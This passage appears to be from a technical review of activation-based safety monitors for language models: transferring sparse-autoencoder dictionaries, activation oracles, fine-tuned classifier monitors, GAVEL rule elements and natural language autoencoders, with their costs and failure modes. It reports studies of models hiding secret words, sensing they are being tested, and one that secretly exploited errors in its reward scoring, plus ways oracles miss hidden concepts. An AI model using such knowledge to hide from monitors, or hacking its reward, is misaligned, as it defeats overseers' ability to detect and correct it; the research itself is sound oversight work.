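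Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, instead translate every model's activations into one shared space. They built the space from four small models, then fitted a linear translation for a fifth, OLMo-2-7B, using unlabelled text. Probes trained in the shared space had a mean AUROC of 0.966 on the original four models and 0.959 on OLMo, over nine properties that included toxicity, refusal and sycophancy. Several of these properties were very easy to detect, with scores at or near 1 on every model. For bias, the score was 0.853 on OLMo and at least 0.956 on the original models.

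The paper reports that a single dictionary in the shared space also remained usable across the models. If that holds for larger models, a company could pay $F$ once for several models as well as for several tasks. However, the researchers included only models that passed a compatibility test. The models they kept correctly matched at least 90% of texts with a reference model, and those they rejected matched at most 5%.

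### Carrying a dictionary over to a new model

A dictionary trained on a base model often works on the chat version too. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced a chat model's activations with a base dictionary's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. On Mistral-7B, the base dictionary preserved 98.85% of the model's performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. The transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, which the researchers traced to unusually large differences between the base and chat models' weights.

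A course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, found the same contrast after further training. On a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics, the old dictionary's explained variance fell from 0.68 to 0.58. On a version of Gemma 2B fine-tuned for Python code, it fell from 0.97 to −10.27, far worse than replacing every activation with the average one. The cosine similarity between old and new activations was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. An engineer can measure this similarity in advance without labels, but two cases are too few to show that low similarity reliably predicts that a dictionary will fail.

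A monitor built on a dictionary may stop working on a new model even when reconstruction stays good, because different features may be active. Galichin and colleagues applied dictionaries trained on six base models to the chat versions of those models. Reconstruction became only 7% to 8% worse. Most of that came from the switch to chat text, and the new weights added 2% to 3%. But on tokens where the two models' activations differed noticeably, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

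For both the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, the team listed the 64 features whose strength rose most on harmful prompts compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. An engineer who had built a monitor from the base model's list would probably have to choose its features again for the chat model, although the dictionary still worked. The overlap may be unusually small here because the researchers measured features at the last token before the reply, where the chat model's features may already reflect a coming refusal, and because the base model received its prompts in a different format.

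A team can update a dictionary with much less training than a new one needs. Tillman and Mossing adapted theirs from base GPT-4o to the chat version with about 6% as many tokens as the original training. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, translated the weights of a small model's dictionary and used them to start training a larger model's, which could halve the compute needed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, study dictionaries trained on a base model and its chat version together. These can show which concepts changed between the two, and so which monitors a team should check first.

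Updating the dictionary still leaves the work on each monitor. Its features may have moved, as they did when Li and colleagues adapted a dictionary to safety text and had to describe every feature again. If the update costs $F'$ and rechecking each feature monitor costs $r_f$, a dictionary saves money on a new model only when

$$F' + N r_f < N r_p$$

where $r_p$ is the cost of refitting or repairing one probe and testing it. For a probe whose labels describe only the text, $r_p$ is mostly the cost of testing, which a feature monitor needs as well. The dictionary then has almost nothing left to save, however many monitors the team runs. It has more to offer for behaviours such as deception, where a new probe needs new labels, provided that the features keep their meaning from one model to the next.

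## General monitors that take questions in plain language

Even with a shared dictionary, an engineer has to build and test a monitor for each new problem. Several newer methods try to shorten this work by letting people describe in plain language what they want to detect. Most of them use a language model as the monitor, which makes them much easier to use than a probe. But a language model can give a confident answer that has no basis in the activations.

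### How an activation oracle works

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers written questions about them. Earlier researchers had trained models like this for narrow purposes, such as answering questions about a system prompt. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) wanted one that could answer any question.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a film review is positive.

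1. The engineer runs the review through the original model and saves, for example, three activations from layer 18.
2. The engineer writes a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, three placeholder tokens and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. The oracle begins to process this prompt. After its second layer, the software adds one saved activation to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder.
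4. The oracle processes the remaining layers and writes an answer.

A saved activation $v_i$ may be much longer or shorter than the oracle's own activation $h_i$, so the software rescales it before adding it:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

If $h_i$ has length 10 and $v_i$ has length 200, the software adds a vector of length 10 in the direction of $v_i$. The oracle never receives the text of the review.

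The copy has to learn to use this kind of input. Karvonen and colleagues trained it with LoRA on about a million examples of three kinds:

- 600,000 examples asked for the tokens just before or after the ones that produced the activations. Any text can supply these examples, and they need no labels.
- 336,000 examples asked yes-or-no questions from seven labelled datasets, such as whether a statement is true.
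- 64,000 examples asked about the instructions in a system prompt, such as the tone it sets for the assistant.

Training the monitor took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. A team trains it once per model and can then ask any number of questions.

### Oracles as classifiers

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on seven classification datasets left out of training, including ones about news topics and the language of a text. The oracle received a single activation from near the end of each text. The trained oracles scored higher than untrained copies of the models, which were close to chance. Oracles trained only on system-prompt questions did worse than those with the full training mix, as the researchers expected, because they had not been trained on classification. One oracle can therefore answer new yes-or-no questions without new labels. But this experiment didn't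 compare oracles with probes, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a team would lose by replacing a probe with an oracle.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) compared oracles with linear probes on a set of difficult tasks about a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Oracles trained specifically for these tasks quite consistently matched the probes but never significantly outperformed them. This is a poor result for oracles as classifiers, because training one for a particular task requires labelled examples, just as training a probe does, and the oracle takes far more compute to run.

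Without such training, an oracle's answers can understate the information behind them. When asked whether a model's replies were sycophantic, the oracle answered "No" to almost everything, so its accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing. When Bauer and colleagues measured how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No", the AUROC was 0.83. A team that uses an oracle to raise alarms therefore needs a separate threshold for each question.

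A harder problem is that an oracle might reconstruct the original text from the activations and then judge that text, even though an ordinary text monitor could judge it directly. The researchers call this text inversion. Bauer and colleagues once trained a model on the same questions but gave it the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't regard this single run as strong evidence. If the result held generally, oracles would have no advantage as monitors, but they could still help researchers find out what a particular activation contains.

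The team tried to discourage text inversion by changing the training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. With this and other changes, the average score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The oracles still often invented details.

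Asking the same question repeatedly can filter out some of these inventions. In a test called Taboo, researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle has to name the word. One oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then asked it ten times and accepted an answer only if it came up at least eight times. The accepted answers were 94.3% correct, but they covered only 19.4% of cases. The filter kept about two fifths of the correct answers and took ten times the computation.

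### A word that a probe can find and the oracle can't name

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a particular model's activations made it worse at reading that model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five secret words, trained oracles on the copies' activations, and asked each oracle to name the word.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word named |
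|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

These results are for models that gave clues about the word and had no other fine-tuning. When the models had learned to refuse questions about the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

Linear probes could detect the secret word in the oracle's own activations even when the oracle didn't name it. The information had reached the oracle, but its middle-to-late layers then suppressed it. Perhaps the word left a trace in all the training activations but seldom helped to answer a training question, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

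When the researchers ran probes on the word-hiding models themselves, examples from the same fine-tuned model appeared in both the training and test data, so the probes may have learned to recognise the model instead of the word. The results show that something linked to the word is present, but a probe might not find the same word in a model it wasn't trained on.

Retraining an oracle for every new model could teach it to overlook whatever that model persistently hides. In this experiment, keeping the oracle trained on the original model was much safer. When an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is only weak evidence that the concept is absent, and the same is true of an inactive dictionary feature.

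### Classifiers that learn one question and receive another

A language model can also read the text itself and answer a written question about it. Fine-tuning on labelled examples makes it more accurate. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) tested whether the improvement carries over to other questions. They trained Qwen3 models to answer with a single token, 1 or 0, and used the probability of a 1 as the score.

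One model learned to detect conversations in which a user wanted help with cyberattacks. The researchers then asked it whether an AI agent had taken a dangerous action that nobody had requested. They measured how much of the benefit of direct training it had gained:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{other task}} - A_{\text{untrained}}}{A_{\text{direct}} - A_{\text{untrained}}}$$

where $A$ is the AUROC on the new question. The share was 75%. If, for instance, direct training would raise AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90, training on cyberattacks would raise it to 0.875.

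This is much better than most of the transfer between kinds of deception described earlier, probably in part because the classifier takes the new question as input, while a reused probe gets no information about what has changed. The two tasks were also fairly similar, and the benefit was smaller when the training task was less related. The most useful result for a team with few examples of its real target may be that adding cyberattack data still helped when it outnumbered the target data 14 to 1.

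Sometimes the models ignored the new question. One model, after training on harmful requests, was asked whether the user was French. It kept answering yes to the kinds of harm it had seen in training, although it had answered correctly before training. Another model, trained on a question specifically about cyberattacks, also flagged chemical harm and misinformation. Both models had learned their task from the training examples instead of the prompt.

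Martin and Roger largely corrected both faults by training the models on general instructions afterwards, which reduced accuracy on the original task only slightly. Anyone who plans to change a classifier's question should still check, on texts that resemble its training data, that its answers change too.

### Rules made from reusable elements

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) still uses a small classifier on activations, but trains it to detect 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, taxation and payment tools. People can combine and reuse these elements in different rules. For example, the rule for scammers posing as a tax authority raises an alarm if both a threat and taxation appear in a conversation.

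To build the detector, the team had GPT-4.1 write about 300 short texts for each element. They told the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations as it wrote. They then trained a small neural network on these recordings to recognise all 23 elements. The elements work like a very small dictionary whose entries people chose and labelled in advance. If the necessary elements already exist, a new monitor only needs a new rule.

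The paper's nine rules share some elements. "Create content" appears in four of them and "threaten" in three. But the rule for SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, needs two elements that no other rule uses, so it took about as much work as a new probe would.

On Mistral-7B, the rules had a mean AUROC of 0.99 over the nine kinds of misuse, compared with 0.97 for a classifier trained directly on activations from misuse conversations. The more practical advantage of the rules was fewer false alarms. The direct classifier flagged an average of 7% of harmless conversations about related subjects, and the rules flagged less than 1%.

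These tests favoured the rules in some ways. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, and the team set the thresholds using 50 misuse conversations per category, so each category still needed labelled examples. The false-positive rate was 8.8% on ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, that rate would mean about 88 false alarms for every harmful conversation detected, even if the rules missed none. On a second dataset of everyday dialogues, the rate was only 0.8%.

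The element texts were all in English, but in four categories the rules caught 86% to 98% of misuse conversations in Spanish and Mandarin. The texts also worked for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, although each model needed new recordings and a newly trained detector.

The rules are easy to inspect, which makes their faults easy to see. The rule against election propaganda requires only content creation and electoral politics, so, read literally, it also covers a neutral summary of the parties' policies. A probe could make the same mistake without anyone noticing. The element detector is much less transparent than the rules. If its "threaten" output also responded to angry customers, someone would have to find this by testing, because it wouldn't show in the rule.

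### Descriptions without a question

Every method so far needs somebody to decide what to look for. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes whatever an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two language models. A verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training makes this error as small as possible:

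$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The principle is the same as in a sparse autoencoder, with a few short paragraphs in place of feature strengths.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the monitored model and are first trained on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Without this step, the verbalizer produces nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor reproduce the activations. After training on the summaries alone, the pair explains 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and the full training raises this to between 60% and 80%.

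The reward measures reconstruction rather than the truth of the descriptions, many of which contain false details. For a passage about Korean history, one description included a historical source that was not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than specific claims, and that true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

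They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. But *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increase as the descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour. Chen slowed this increase in three model families by training the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that would fit a description.

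Training made the descriptions only slightly more useful for classification, raising accuracy on Claude Opus 4.6 from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all their tests of this kind.

The case for these monitors is stronger when they look for something the text may not show, such as whether a model suspects that it is being tested. In one experiment, another model read descriptions of 50 random tokens from the response in each transcript and checked whether any referred to a test. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. But in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed less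 suspicion than the model's own words did. The model stated its suspicion in a small part of a long response, which a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could identify the period of a book, the native language of an essay's writer or the age of a blogger, where the answers were known. It was nearly always more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text, so the activations held information that it couldn't otherwise report. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. A company that can afford a stronger model to read the text may have less need for the descriptions.

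All the scores rose during the first 100 steps of training, but some then fell even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions may lose details useful to an auditor as they gain details that help the reconstructor. They reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

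### Labels, cost and fluent mistakes

| Monitor | Training labels for a new question | What people can read | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | A score | Negligible |
| Feature monitor | Usually | Features and their weights | Small |
| GAVEL | None, if the elements exist | The rule and the tokens that triggered it | Under 1% more time per token |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | None, with some loss of accuracy | The question and a score | A language model reads the whole text |
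| Activation oracle | None, but needed to match a probe | A written answer | A language model reads the activations and the question |
| NLA | None | Short paragraphs for each activation | About 500 generated tokens per activation |

The second column covers only training. Setting thresholds and testing still require labelled examples, so a method that takes questions in plain language removes only part of the labelling.

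Describing a single activation in 500 generated tokens takes about 4 trillion multiplications on a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B. That is roughly a thousand times what a monitor with 1,000 features needs for an entire 1,000-token passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An oracle needs less computation because it can take many activations at once and answer in a word. If the activations and the question came to 100 tokens, it would need about 800 billion multiplications.

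Describing the average of many activations also saves computation, but it has the same drawback as mean pooling in a probe. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging helped reveal invented facts, which affected a whole stretch of text, as long as the averaging window was no longer than that stretch. But averaging made the secret word in Taboo harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply.

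An oracle can give a convincing reason for a wrong answer, whereas a probe gives only a score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalizers into oracles and asked one about a reply on electronic locks. It invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers found such errors harder to spot than those in unprompted descriptions, because the oracle can build a plausible story around the question. Rewording a question could also shift the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

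A fluent but false description does less harm when someone can check it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate why a model behaved oddly. The model had secretly learned to exploit known errors in the system that scored its replies. Agents that could read NLA descriptions identified this even without access to the model's training data, while dictionary features did not reliably help. The agents could test each idea by talking to the model, so a false description mostly wasted time.

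A deployed monitor could use descriptions in a similar way. A probe would read every token, the NLA would describe only the few activations with the highest scores, and a reviewer would compare those descriptions with the conversation. This would keep the amount of computation manageable, but the reviewer would still need evidence from outside the description before accepting its explanation of the alarm.
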